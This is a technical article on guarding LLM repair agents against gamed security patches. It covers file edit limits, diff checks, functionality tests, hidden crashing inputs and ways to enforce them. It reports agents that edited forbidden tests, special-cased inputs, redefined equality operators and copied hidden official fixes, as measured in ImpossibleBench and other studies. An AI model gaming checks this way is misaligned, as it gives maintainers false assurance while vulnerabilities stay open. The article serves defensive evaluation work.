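# Guardrails against gamed security patches: edit limits, diff checks, functionality tests and unseen crashing inputs

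## How a repair loop works and how a wrong patch passes it

A memory-safety bug lets a program read or write memory outside the area it should be using. C and C++ programs are especially prone to them because those languages leave it to the programmer to check that a length fits the buffer it applies to. An attacker who controls the length can crash the program and sometimes take it over. Fuzzers, which run a program on huge numbers of mutated inputs and keep the ones that crash it, have found thousands of these bugs in open-source code. In *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026) describe a backlog that far outpaces developers' capacity to triage it.

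Researchers and companies now use language models to write the patches. The model usually works as an agent that calls tools to read the source code, edit it, rebuild the program and replay an input known to crash it. If the program still crashes, the agent reads the new output and edits again. The weak point of this repair loop is its stopping rule. Testing whether a program still crashes on one particular input is easy, but the program can pass that test while the bug remains. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) compared this test with much stricter validation in *PATCHBENCH* and found that the test alone overstated the success of 11 repair agents by a factor of 1.83 on average.

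### The loop, step by step

A repair loop needs a reproducer, a harness and a sanitizer before the agent starts. The reproducer is an input that makes the vulnerable program crash or trip a detector. Much of the literature calls it a proof of concept (PoC) or a proof of vulnerability (PoV). The harness is a small program that feeds test or fuzzing inputs to the code under test, and the sanitizer is the detector.

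Sanitizers detect illegal memory accesses that might otherwise go unnoticed. For example, a program may keep running after it writes one byte past the end of a buffer. LLVM's *AddressSanitizer* documentation describes a compiler module, which adds checks to the program, and a run-time library. At the first illegal access, the program prints a report and exits with a non-zero code. In Microsoft's demonstration, copying ten bytes into a nine-byte buffer triggers an error. The checks typically halve the program's speed, and LLVM warns against linking the library into production software, so the sanitizer is present only in test builds. Developers turn it on with a build flag, `-fsanitize=address`, so anyone who can edit the build can remove it.

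The report is the agent's main evidence. It gives the kind of error, the size of the access and the chain of function calls that led to the error, with file names and line numbers. It covers only the code that ran on that one input.

Wang and colleagues built a repair agent called Kumushi, whose loop is a good concrete case:

1. The agent receives the sanitizer report and the source of 20 functions that earlier analysis linked to the crash. It works in a fresh copy of the project.
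2. It explores the code with read-only tools, then edits source files by replacing strings of text.
3. A verifier compiles the edited project with AddressSanitizer.
4. If the build succeeds, the verifier replays the reproducer.
5. If the replay shows no sanitizer error, the verifier runs the project's existing test suite.

When any check fails, the verifier sends the failure output back to the agent, which resumes reading and editing. One validation takes about 30 seconds, and the system caps each run at 150 turns. The run ends with the first patch that passes all three checks. In the prompt, Wang and colleagues forbid the agent to improve or simplify the patch after it passes. LoopRepair, the system in *Well Begun is Half Done* (2025), has a looser rule and stops when a patch passes the reproducer or the iterations run out.

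The replay step needs a rule for what counts as a pass. Kumushi's prompt defines a pass as exit code 0, or a non-zero exit code without a sanitizer error. Accepting non-zero codes makes sense because a repaired program should reject a malformed file, and many programs do so by exiting with an error. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, likewise count only crashes that come from the vulnerability. They also replay each reproducer ten times, because some bugs, such as race conditions, appear only on some runs.

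A repair loop uses the same reproducer to show the agent what to repair and then to check whether the repair worked. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) calls this the oracle-reuse problem (in testing, an "oracle" is whatever determines pass or fail). An agent that optimises for the check can pass it with a patch that handles only the reproducer's input.

A gamed patch passes the loop's checks without removing the vulnerability, or passes them by removing behaviour the users want. The term does not imply intent, and human maintainers write such patches too, as Iranmanesh and colleagues show with plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. An archive entry could write a file outside the target directory. The maintainers' 2016 fix checked that the file's path began with the target directory's path, which stopped the reported attack. But files in a sibling directory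 whose name starts with the target's name also pass this check, and the vulnerability stayed open for more than nine years.

### Two ways for a check to be wrong

A check can accept a wrong patch (a false acceptance) or reject a correct one (a false rejection). Le and colleagues give an example of each.

The false acceptance concerns PHP's `range()` function, which crashed on the arguments 9.9 and an empty array. One possible patch raises an error whenever either operand is not a string. It stops the crash and passes the test suite that existed before the fix, but it also rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, a call that PHP is meant to allow. The false rejection came from the evaluation framework. Some agents write their own tests while they work, and these edits conflicted with the tests that the framework later tried to add to the same file. The framework therefore marked a correct patch as failed.

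Wrongly accepting a patch and wrongly rejecting one cause different harms. Le and colleagues regard a patch that stops the reproducer from triggering the crash but breaks part of a feature as strictly worse than no patch, because it gives false assurance and hides the vulnerability. They add that developers increasingly train models on runs that passed, so each false acceptance can also teach a model to write shallow patches. A false rejection leads to a retry or takes up a reviewer's time. Inside a loop it can do more damage, because the agent uses the failure message to choose its next edit. Wang and colleagues evidently worried about this, since their prompt warns the agent, in capitals, not to abandon a correct approach just because validation failed, and not to fall back to a patch that merely masks the symptom.

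Suppose a loop lets through 100 patches, 60 correct and 40 wrong, and someone adds a check that rejects 30 of the wrong ones and 6 of the correct ones. The check's false acceptance rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%, and its false rejection rate is 6 out of 60, or 10%. The share of wrong patches among those that pass falls from 40% to about 16%. Judging a check requires both rates, because a check that rejects every patch has a false acceptance rate of zero. The sections below therefore give both rates for each guardrail, or state that nobody has measured them.

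Calculating either rate requires knowing which patches are correct. Benchmarks include a reference fix for this, usually the maintainers' own patch or a corrected version of it, but a newly found bug has no reference fix.

### A length byte and a 64-byte buffer

The following C code shows how each check behaves. It reads records from a file. Each record has a length byte, n, followed by n bytes of text, and the file format allows at most 64 bytes of text. The program stores titles and authors in separate buffers, and the functions that parse them share a helper.

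```c
unsigned char title[64], author[64];

/* in[0] is the length byte n; the text follows it */
int copy_field(unsigned char *out, const unsigned char *in, size_t len)
{
    if (len < 1 || len - 1 < in[0])
        return -1;                  /* the file is cut short */
    unsigned char n = in[0];
    memcpy(out, in + 1, n);         /* the bug: n can reach 255 */
    return 0;
}

int parse_title(const unsigned char *in, size_t len)
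{
    return copy_field(title, in, len);
}

int parse_author(const unsigned char *in, size_t len)
{
    return copy_field(author, in, len);
}
```

The reproducer is a title record with n = 90. The copy runs 26 bytes past the end of `title`, so AddressSanitizer stops the program and reports an illegal write of 90 bytes in `copy_field`, called from `parse_title`.

The correct fix goes into the shared helper:

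```diff
     unsigned char n = in[0];
+    if (n > 64)
+        return -1;
     memcpy(out, in + 1, n);
```

It refuses all 191 lengths that overflow the buffer (65 to 255) and still accepts 64, for both titles and authors. The format limits this text to 64 bytes. If it allowed longer text, enlarging both buffers to 255 bytes would be the better fix, and a test that required the program to refuse n = 90 would wrongly reject that fix.

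Four other patches also make the reproducer stop crashing. The crudest removes the sanitizer, here from a project whose Makefile sets the flag:

```diff
-CFLAGS = -g -fsanitize=address
+CFLAGS = -g
```

The copy still overruns the buffer, possibly into `author`, but nothing reports it. Under the pass rule in Kumushi's prompt, even an ordinary segmentation fault would count as a success, because it comes without a sanitizer error. The same prompt bars the agent from editing Makefiles and build scripts. Iranmanesh and colleagues guard against a related mistake by classifying each replay as reproduced, blocked or inconclusive. Build failures, timeouts and missing harnesses are inconclusive, so broken infrastructure cannot count as a repair. A build that has lost its sanitizer should also be inconclusive.

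Another patch special-cases the input:

```diff
     unsigned char n = in[0];
+    if (n >= 90)
+        return -1;
     memcpy(out, in + 1, n);
```

This patch stops most of the dangerous lengths, but the 25 from 65 to 89 still overflow the buffer. Wang and colleagues found similar patches when they sorted agents' shallow fixes into types. They call this type a trigger block, meaning a patch that blocks one observed form of input without enforcing the general rule.

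An agent can also delete the line that crashes:

```diff
-    memcpy(out, in + 1, n);
```

Deleting the copy removes the overflow but leaves every title and author blank. The test suite will catch this if any test reads a title back, but not if it only checks that `parse_title` returns 0 on a valid file. Shen and colleagues describe a real case in nDPI, a library that analyses network traffic. Buttercup, an automated repair system from the security company Trail of Bits, avoided an overflow by deleting the whole block that extracts metadata from encrypted connections. They also point out that deletion can be the right repair, such as removing the second free when a program frees the same memory twice.

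The last wrong patch has the right condition in the wrong place:

```diff
 int parse_title(const unsigned char *in, size_t len)
 {
+    if (len > 0 && in[0] > 64)
+        return -1;
     return copy_field(title, in, len);
 }
```

An author record with n = 90 still overflows. This mistake is easy to make from the sanitizer report, which doesn't mention `parse_author` because that function never ran on the reproducer. Shen and colleagues found the same kind of mistake in a patch for mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby language. The compiler packed function arguments wrongly, and the crash came later, in the code that reads them. The agent added a check to only one of several argument-reading routines, so similar array operations that use other routines could still read out of bounds.

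Four guardrails apply to these patches. An edit scope is the set of files a patch may change. A patch lint is a set of automatic rules that flag suspicious changes in the diff without running the code. A functionality test checks that the program still works on valid input. A held-out variant is a different input that triggers the same vulnerability and that the agent never sees.

| Patch | What stays wrong | Guardrail that should catch it | What the guardrail needs |
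|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitizer removed from the Makefile | The whole bug | Edit scope | The Makefile outside the permitted files |
| Early return if n is 90 or more | Lengths 65 to 89 overflow | Held-out variant; perhaps patch lint | A record with n between 65 and 89; a rule against comparisons that fit the reproducer |
| Copy deleted | Titles and authors stay blank | Functionality test; perhaps patch lint | A test that parses a short title and compares the text; a rule against deleted code |
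| Guard in `parse_title` only | Long author records overflow | Held-out variant | An author record with n above 64 |
| Correct fix | Nothing | None | Patch lint may flag it anyway |

The bottom row is included because the correct fix looks so much like the special-case patch. Both add an early return and compare n with a number, so a lint rule that flags every new early return guarded by a literal number will reject both. Replacing 64 with `sizeof title` would remove the number but leave the early return. The guard in `parse_title` is even harder to detect from the diff alone, because its condition is the same as the correct one.

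In this example, a held-out variant can fail to expose the special-case patch as wrong. A title record with n = 200 is a different input that triggers the same bug, but the patch blocks it. Only 25 of the 191 overflowing lengths expose the patch, so a variant with a length drawn at random from the 191 would catch it about 13% of the time.

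## Deciding which files a patch may change

The patch that deletes `-fsanitize=address` from the Makefile passes the loop's checks without changing the program. An edit scope stops it because the loop rejects any patch whose diff includes a path outside the scope. This check takes milliseconds and needs no build. Writing the scope rule is harder, because many kinds of file affect the verdict and some correct fixes have to change them.

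### Files that decide the verdict

Each edit below would let a wrong patch for the length-byte bug pass.

| File class | Typical files | An edit that changes the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Build files and compiler flags | Makefile, `CMakeLists.txt`, Dockerfile, `build.sh` | Removes the sanitizer, or leaves the faulty code out of the build |
| Harnesses | Fuzz targets, usually in C or C++ | Returns early on long inputs, so the reproducer never reaches `parse_title` |
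| Tests and expected outputs | Test sources, files of stored output | Changes the expected title to an empty string, so the patch that deletes the copy passes |
| Stored reproducers | The saved crashing inputs | Changes n from 90 to 9 |
| Sanitizer option and suppression files | Ignore lists, suppression lists, run-time options | Sets the exit code for sanitizer errors to 0 |
| Continuous-integration scripts | Workflow files, test runners | Skips a test, or discards its exit code |

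The exit-code edit matters because, under Kumushi's prompt, exit code 0 counts as a pass. A loop that applied this rule literally would accept a run even if AddressSanitizer had printed a full error report.

Edits to build files can have the widest effects. Much of the research on automated repair uses bugs from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes more than 1,000 open-source projects. Each project supplies a `project.yaml` with its metadata, a Dockerfile that sets up the build environment and a `build.sh` that compiles the project and its harnesses. As *RELAY* (2026) describes, the Dockerfile may also download system packages and source archives, and the build script may run code generators or select the compiler. An edit to any of these can change the program under test while the sanitizer stays on.

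A patch can also remove the vulnerable code from the build. *Automated Detection of Configuration-Specific Security Vulnerabilities via Patch Analysis* (Paixão, Santos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of CVE-2015-1421, a use-after-free in the Linux kernel's support for the SCTP network protocol. The vulnerable code is reachable only in kernels compiled with the option `CONFIG_IP_SCTP`. Switching that option off would stop any reproducer from working, but the bug would remain for everyone who needs SCTP. A check that looked only for a missing sanitizer flag would not detect this change. Paixão and colleagues cite earlier work that found over 65% of the kernel's feature-selection logic in the build system rather than in the C code.

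Ordinary maintenance of these files can also mislead the reproducer test. Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *ARVO*, assembled 6,138 reproducible OSS-Fuzz vulnerabilities from 311 projects. To find each fix, they searched the project's history for the commit after which the reproducer stopped crashing, then checked samples by hand. In 200 cases their result agreed at least partly with OSS-Fuzz's own records, and every false fix they found among these was a change to the harness or compilation settings.

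The agent that writes the patch must not be able to change the stored reproducers, and in some systems other agents must not be able to change the program. Iranmanesh and colleagues pair a patching agent with an exploiting agent that searches for inputs the patch fails to stop. The patching agent may edit the program but not the stored inputs. The exploiting agent may add inputs, but if it could also edit the program, it could weaken it and report an easy bypass, so it is not allowed to.

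### Lists of allowed and forbidden files

A forbidden list names files that a patch may not change, such as those in the table, and permits everything else. It is quick to write and rejects few correct fixes, but it misses files its author did not think of, mainly new ones. For example, GNU make looks for `GNUmakefile` before `Makefile`, so an agent that may not edit the Makefile can add a `GNUmakefile` without the sanitizer flag. The forbidden list will allow this unless it also names `GNUmakefile`.

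An allowed list permits changes only to the program's source files, so it blocks changes to the `GNUmakefile`. But a pattern such as `*.c` also matches harnesses and tests written in C. Finding the harnesses by hand is unreliable because a repository can have many of them. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the repositories that DARPA, the US defence research agency, used for its AI Cyber Challenge. They counted between one and 55 harnesses in each, with the most in nDPI. It is safer to take the list of harnesses from the build script that compiles them.

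Combining the two lists closes most of these gaps. For a project that keeps its code in `src`, the rule might read:

```
allow    src/**/*.c   src/**/*.h   src/**/*.y
refuse   src/fuzz/**  src/tests/**
refuse   src/generated/**  src/third_party/**
refuse   new files
refuse   everything else
```

If one rule permits a change and another refuses it, the refusal applies. Refusing new files has little downside when most fixes are a few lines long. It also prevents a problem with quoted includes, where the compiler searches the including file's own directory first, so a new header could displace an existing one of the same name. The exception is tests that the agent writes for its own use. Such edits caused the false rejection that Le and colleagues found, so the loop should discard them and judge the rest of the diff.

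The rule includes the `.y` pattern because many parsers are written as a grammar file, which a tool such as Bison turns into C. If the agent edits the generated C file, the next build may overwrite the edit, and the agent will see the same crash again without knowing why. If the build does not regenerate the file, the patch passes but disappears when a maintainer next changes the grammar. A rule that allows only `.c` and `.h` files would therefore let the agent edit the generated file but not the grammar, where a fix would last. Build files can also be generated. PHP's build generates its configuration in several stages before compiling, so a forbidden list has to include the inputs to those stages as well as the final Makefile.

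Vendored libraries, meaning third-party code that a project has copied into its own repository, also look like ordinary source. A patch to one protects only this project, and only until the next import of the library overwrites it. A maintainer should therefore decide whether to make the change, and can send the fix to the library's developers. Other projects include a library as a Git submodule, a pointer to a particular commit in another repository, so the project's own diff shows only the changed pointer. Mei and colleagues traced one OSS-Fuzz fix into a submodule where the existing database had recorded only the pointer update. Vulnerabilities in their dataset involve about four dependencies on average, so anyone writing a file rule should decide in advance which of those repositories the agent may edit.

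Neither kind of list can stop a change inside a permitted source file that switches the sanitizer off for one function. Detecting that requires rules applied to the diff itself.

### The file rules in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The best-documented file rules come from the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, in which seven teams' systems found and repaired vulnerabilities with no human help. The scored round used 48 challenges built from real open-source projects. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) required each patch to change only C or Java source, depending on the language of the challenge. A patch could not remove the vulnerability by modifying the harness, or pass the functionality tests by modifying the tests' source.

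The language rule is an allowlist, so it excludes Makefiles, Dockerfiles, option files and most stored test output. Harnesses and tests need separate rules because they are often in the same language as the program. DARPA defined both rules by an edit's effect, so a harmless edit to a harness would not break the harness rule. An automated loop cannot judge an edit's purpose, so it would have to refuse every edit to a harness.

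A patch that broke a rule scored nothing and counted as an inaccurate submission. Losing the patch's points was the larger penalty, since a scoring patch was worth up to 6 points, against 2 for a crashing input. Under the guide, each challenge score was multiplied by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of the team's submissions that were accurate. A system with three accurate submissions and one inaccurate one lost 0.4% of its score, and one with equal numbers lost about 6%. A patch that built but failed the functionality tests also scored nothing, but it left the accuracy figure unchanged because DARPA reasoned that developers normally revise patches after seeing test results.

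The three file limits were new in the final. DARPA's *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024) had required only "source code patches" and relied on private tests and a ban on patches that avoid sanitizer detection.

In some of DARPA's challenges, the systems received a recent change to a project and had to repair whatever vulnerability it had introduced or exposed. DARPA noted that such a change might enable old vulnerable code by altering a configuration setting. If the setting is in a build file, the obvious repair is to restore its old value, but the language rule forbids that. Rejecting the repair is reasonable if users are meant to be able to enable the code, since it would still be vulnerable, but it is a false rejection if the setting was switched on by mistake.

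The competition's results do not show how often the file rules mattered. Team Atlanta, which finished first, submitted plausible patches for 42 vulnerabilities, and the organisers awarded points for 31 after manual inspection. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the team's account of its system, the organisers did not disclose the detailed results, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of the patches for the other 11 broke a file rule. The competition was also a poor test of how often the rules block valid fixes. Zhang and colleagues report that the organisers wrote most of the 63 vulnerabilities (40 in C and 23 in Java) by hand, so a fix in the same language presumably existed for nearly all of them.

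### Correct fixes that need other files

Real projects have no such guarantee. Limiting patches to the program's main language rules out several kinds of correct fix:

- **Build options.** The size of a buffer may come from a compiler flag such as `-DTITLE_MAX=64`, and the right fix may be to raise it. A fix that adds a source file usually has to add it to the Makefile too.
- **Dependency updates.** If the bug is in a library that the Dockerfile downloads, the fix is to download a newer version.
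- **Grammar files**, unless the rule lists them as source.
- **A second language.** A Java project may crash inside a C library that it calls, and video decoders often have their fastest routines in assembly.

How often a correct fix needs changes outside C or C++ source files is unknown. Meta selected the 136 bugs in AutoPatchBench, its benchmark of repair agents, from ARVO, partly by requiring that the known fix edit at least one C or C++ file that is not a fuzzing harness. This excluded every bug fixed entirely in other files, and Meta did not report how many there were. The benchmark may still include fixes that change both a C file and a build file, but no published results list them separately. An agent's score on AutoPatchBench therefore shows little about how many correct fixes a source-only rule would block.

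Mei and colleagues counted the files changed by roughly 4,600 distinct fixes in ARVO. They found that 63% of the fixes change a single file and 90% change four or fewer, but they did not break the files down by type.

Data from Paixão and colleagues give a rough upper limit on the share of security patches that change no C code, which a rule allowing only C edits would block. They collected security patches of every kind, not only fixes for crashes found by fuzzing. Their tool can analyse a patch only if it changes C code, and it succeeded on 280 of the 298 patches for FFmpeg, a library that processes audio and video. At most 18 of the FFmpeg patches, or 6%, therefore changed no C code. The same calculation gives at most 29% for Linux and 53% for PHP, but these limits are very loose because the tool also failed on missing commits and on build scripts it could not interpret. Even the 6% leaves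 out patches that changed both C code and a build file, which the rule would also block.

No published study gives the share of OSS-Fuzz or ARVO fixes that need a file outside the main source. ARVO's data is public, and the count would go as follows:

1. Sort every file in each fix into classes: program source, harness, test, build file, generator input, dependency or documentation.
2. Ignore documentation and tests, which maintainers often add in the same commit and which the repair itself does not need.
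3. Where a fix still touches a forbidden file, remove that part, rebuild, replay the reproducer and run the project's tests. If everything passes, the forbidden part was probably unnecessary.
4. Inspect by hand the fixes that fail this step or lie entirely in forbidden files.

The inspection matters because Mei and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the fixes they located are wrong, mainly because the change suppressed the crash without repairing the bug. These include changes to harnesses and compilation settings. Without the inspection, a team would count them as correct fixes that the rule blocks, although the rule is meant to block them. Even the corrected figure would somewhat overstate how often the rule prevents a correct fix, since an agent can sometimes find a different one in the permitted files. Rebuilding is slow, but only the fixes that reach the third step need it, and a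 team can sort its own past security fixes in an afternoon.

How many good fixes an edit limit blocks also depends on the agent's job. *Keeping Fuzzers on Duty* (2026) reports on agents that repair broken fuzzing builds. Maintainers merged 29 of their fixes, 19 of which changed the project's OSS-Fuzz files, such as the Dockerfile or `build.sh`. A rule that allowed edits only to source files would have blocked all 19. A team that uses one agent to repair both builds and vulnerabilities needs a separate edit scope for each job.

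Nobody has measured how many bad patches a file rule removes, either. The rule is still worth having for build files, harnesses, tests and reproducers, because an agent that can edit them can defeat every later check that depends on them.

### Limits to one function or to the crash trace

Some systems limit edits much further, to the functions in the sanitizer's call trace or to a single function. Meta's reference patch generator collects the source of every function in the trace and asks the model to rewrite one of them.

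In the length-byte example, this limit allows the correct fix in `copy_field`. It also allows the wrong patches that a file rule allows, namely the special-case patch, the deleted copy and the misplaced guard, because `copy_field` and `parse_title` are both in the trace. It would block the alternative fix of enlarging the two buffers, because they are declared outside any function.

Only 54% of the maintainers' fixes in ARVO edit a function in the call trace, so a rule limiting patches to those functions would reject the other 46%. Of the fixes that do, 37% edit the innermost function, where the crash occurs. A rule allowing changes only to that function would accept about 20% of all the fixes. Some bugs that maintainers fixed elsewhere may also have a correct fix within these limits, so the shares of rejected fixes are not false rejection rates.

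Limiting a patch to functions in the stack trace can rule out the correct fix. Meta found in its own case study that crashes often follow from state that went wrong earlier, in a function that had already returned and so no longer appears in the trace. Its generator cannot write a correct patch for such a bug. The mruby bug that Shen and colleagues describe was of this kind. A trace limit would keep an agent near the argument-reading code, where the incomplete patch was made.

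Limiting the patch to one function anywhere in the program is less restrictive. Meta selected 113 of its 136 bugs for a simpler set in which the root cause lies in a single function, so at most 23 bugs, or 17%, need changes to more than one. All 136 bugs had already passed Meta's filters, so that figure may not hold for others.

A one-file limit would reject 37% of the maintainers' fixes in ARVO, but that figure probably overstates the harm, because maintainers often tidy up nearby code in the same commit. *MemRepair* (2026) found that, on general C++ issues its agent had resolved, human patches changed 2.24 files on average and the agent's changed 1.16. An agent that can usually fix an issue in one file does not need the limit, which would still block fixes that require more.

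Wang and colleagues use the narrow list as guidance. Their agent starts from the 20 functions linked to the crash but may also read and edit other source files, so it can trace a bug outside that list.

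## Enforcing the file limits

A file rule only works if the loop enforces it. The loop can do this in five ways, alone or combined. The table lists them from weakest to strongest, by how well they keep an agent's edits from affecting the verdict. The example is the patch that deletes `-fsanitize=address` from the Makefile.

| Method | What happens to the edit | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
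| Tell the agent not to edit the file | It takes effect if the agent makes it anyway | Everything the rule forbids |
| Make the file read-only | The write fails | The agent adds a `GNUmakefile`, or has the rights to undo the protection |
| Hide the file and build outside the agent's reach | The agent has nothing to edit | The agent adds a new file, or finds the hidden one in the version history |
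| Restore protected files before judging | It lasts while the agent works, then disappears | The list of protected files has gaps, or old compiled code survives |
| Apply only the permitted part of the diff to a clean copy and build it elsewhere | It never reaches the program under test | The file rule itself is wrong |

A wrong patch inside a permitted file passes all five. The early return for n ≥ 90 in `copy_field` is one.

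### Telling the agent

Stating the file limits in the prompt is easy and saves work, because an agent given them is less likely to attempt edits that the loop will discard. For example, Wang and colleagues' prompt bars changes to Makefiles and build scripts.

Agents often ignore such instructions when they have no honest way to pass. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured this in *ImpossibleBench*, using general coding tasks rather than crash repair. They took short algorithm problems from LiveCodeBench and issues in real software projects from SWE-bench, then had Claude Sonnet 4 change the tests to contradict the written specification, so that an agent could pass only by violating it. In the "one-off" version, one test expects a wrong value, such as 3 where the right answer is 2. In the "conflicting" version, the correct test stays and a second test expects a different answer for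 the same input. For SWE-bench, the researchers discarded any changed test that the original fix or an empty patch could pass.

The agents could edit the tests, but the prompt told them not to and to put the specification first. They could submit up to ten times and got feedback after each failure. An honest agent fails every task, so an agent's pass rate is its cheating rate. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks.

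The agents cheated in four ways:

- editing the tests;
- writing a special case for the tested input;
- redefining the equality operator so that every comparison succeeds;
- keeping a count of calls so that the same input can return different results.

Only the first method, editing the tests, breaks a file rule. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, it accounted for more than 79% of the cheating by the Claude models and by Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% of those tasks, so it probably edited tests it had been told to leave alone in about 40% of them. The 40% is rough because the breakdown by method pools two versions of the agent software. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods, and each method accounted for more than 14% of their cheating.

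The wording of the prompt had a large effect on how often models cheated. Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, and all four said in capitals not to modify the tests. Under the two loosest, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated on more than 85% of tasks. The strictest also told the agent not to shape its code around the tests, and to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. Under that prompt, GPT-5's rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%, with no statistically significant change in their scores on the original, solvable tasks. The effect was much smaller on SWE-bench, where replacing a loose prompt with a strict one lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 66% to 54% and Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

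In one experiment, cheating also fell when the agent could end the run by submitting a fixed string that asked for a human. GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks dropped from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Opus 4.1's changed much less. Performance on the original tasks suffered fairly little. By contrast, allowing several submissions with feedback, as a repair loop does, raised the cheating rate on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%, averaged over all the models, while the pass rate on the original tasks rose from 80% to 83%.

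An operator could keep the instruction and have a second model check the agent's transcript for violations. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, such monitors detected 86–89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. SWE-bench's multi-file projects are closer to the code that repair agents work on.

These rates are probably higher than they would be in a repair loop, because most memory-safety bugs have a correct fix, while these tasks have no honest solution, and because the models date from 2025. The closest match in crash repair is a bug whose only correct fix lies outside the files the agent may edit. An agent facing such a bug has no honest way to pass either, which is a reason to let it stop and report that the file limits block the fix.

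### Making files read-only

With read-only access, the operating system enforces the rule instead of the prompt, but a read-only flag on the file is a poor way to set this up. On Linux, permission to delete a file depends on the directory that contains it, so an agent that can write to the project's top directory can delete a read-only Makefile and create a new one with the same name, or add a `GNUmakefile` next to it. An agent that owns the file can change the flag, and one that runs as root can usually ignore it.

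It is safer to run the agent as an unprivileged user, mount the whole project read-only in its container, and make only the permitted source directory writable. The build then needs a separate writable directory for its output. Permissions can be too tight, though. Le and colleagues point out that an agent that cannot install a dependency the build needs may fail for reasons unrelated to its ability.

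Zhong and colleagues compared full access to the tests, read-only tests and hidden tests on SWE-bench. With read-only tests, agents did about as well on the original tasks as with full access, and they could no longer cheat by changing a test. This helped most with models like Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly that way. Agents could still cheat by adding special cases or redefining operators. The read-only runs also restored any modified tests before scoring, so the result does not show what file permissions achieve alone.

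### Hiding files

Read-only access does not protect files that lose their value once the agent has read them, such as held-out variants, the developers' tests and, in a benchmark, the reference fix.

Le and colleagues learned this from their own evaluation framework. In an early version, the agent ran as root, which avoided permission errors during builds, and could read and write the folder that held all the material on each bug. The prompt sent the agent to that folder for the build scripts and the reproducer, but the folder also contained the maintainers' fix and the developer's test. To show the effect, the researchers re-created this set-up for a null-pointer crash in PHP's debugger. The agent's first six actions all touched the folder. It found a configuration file that gave the location of the official fix, and its edits were textually identical to that fix.

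Misconfiguration of this kind affected about 5% of the 112 bugs in one complete run, or around six. Restoring files before judging would not have helped, because the agent did not need to change anything in the folder. To fix this, a launch script now copies the files the agent may see into one place, and only the evaluator, which runs after the agent has finished, can read the rest. A newly found bug has no official fix to copy, but a loop that keeps its held-out variants beside its build scripts has the same problem.

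Hidden files can also leak through the Git history. If a team deletes the tests only from the working directory, one Git command can still print them. In another of Le and colleagues' cases, the bug description mentioned that the bug was a regression of an earlier issue. The agent searched the project's history for that issue, found an old commit with the right change and followed it almost line for line. The researchers did not consider this malicious, since a developer would have done the same. Their default set-up deletes the history and starts a new one containing only the vulnerable version. A team repairing a new bug has less reason to do this, because its history contains no fix, but it does need to remove any hidden files from the history it gives the agent.

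Agents can also find fixes and tests on the web. An agent with web search fetched the official fix for a bug in xz, a compression package for the Go language, within its first four actions after reading the description. Even for a new bug in an open-source project, the project's published tests are still online, so hiding them requires cutting off network access. Disabling the agent's search tool is not enough if it can run `curl` from a shell. None of the 13 benchmarks and datasets that Le and colleagues surveyed blocked access at the network level.

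In Zhong and colleagues' comparison, hiding the tests brought the cheating rate close to zero but, unlike read-only access, also lowered the agents' scores on the original tasks. They recommend using either method where feasible.

Evidence from security bugs suggests that hiding some files hurts an agent more than hiding others. Le and colleagues ran an agent on the same bugs with and without the scripts that build and test the project. On the 25 C and C++ bugs, the agent's patches stopped the reproducer for 23 bugs (92%) with the scripts in the prompt and 18 (72%) without them. The difference was small for Go and Rust, where nearly every project builds with the same standard commands. These results come from a single run on few bugs, but they are a good reason to make C and C++ build files read-only rather than hide them.

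On those 25 bugs, the agent stopped the crash in 92% of cases with or without the reproducer, probably because it still had the sanitizer report. On the 62 Go bugs, where the reproducer is a short readable program instead of a binary file, the rate was 69% without it and 95% with it. Part of that gain may come from agents fitting the patch to the one input they could read. The share of patches that also passed the developer's test rose much less, from 42% to 48%.

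Tran, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *ExploreRepair*, testing the LoopRepair system on 35 bugs in C projects. With the reproducer, LoopRepair stopped the crash in 49% of cases using GPT-5.6-Luna and 51% using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Without it, the figures were 31% and 46%. But removing the reproducer also removed the loop, since LoopRepair then accepted the first patch that compiled. Neither comparison tested an agent that cannot open the reproducer but still learns whether its patch stopped the crash, which a real loop could easily allow.

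### Restoring protected files before judging

Restoration lets the agent do what it likes while it works and then puts the protected files back before the loop reaches a verdict. Iranmanesh and colleagues use it in P2Patch to enforce the separate permissions of their exploiting and patching agents. The controlling program does this around every call to an agent:

- **Exploiting agent.** Before the call, it takes a snapshot of the program's source. It then reverses any edit outside the folder of stored inputs.
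- **Patching agent.** Before the call, it takes a snapshot of the folder of stored inputs. It then reverses any edit, deletion, addition or change to a symbolic link in that folder.

A check that only compared the contents of known files would miss the last two kinds of change. An added file can matter because some test runners pick up every file that matches a naming pattern. Iranmanesh and colleagues mention that runners can find the inputs their system places in a project. A symbolic link is a file that points to another file, so an agent could replace a crashing input with a link to a harmless one.

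During a call, the patching agent could still empty a stored input, see the crash disappear and declare the bug fixed. The controlling program would then restore the input and replay it. The target program would crash again, so the loop would reject the bad patch and the agent would have wasted an attempt.

The patching agent's guard covers only the stored inputs. Iranmanesh and colleagues rely on people to check changes to the other files that determine whether a patch passes. Two reviewers, who do not know which model or configuration produced a patch, check it for changes to the build system, deleted or circumvented tests and harnesses, and several other faults. An unattended loop would have to add the build files, tests and harnesses to the snapshot.

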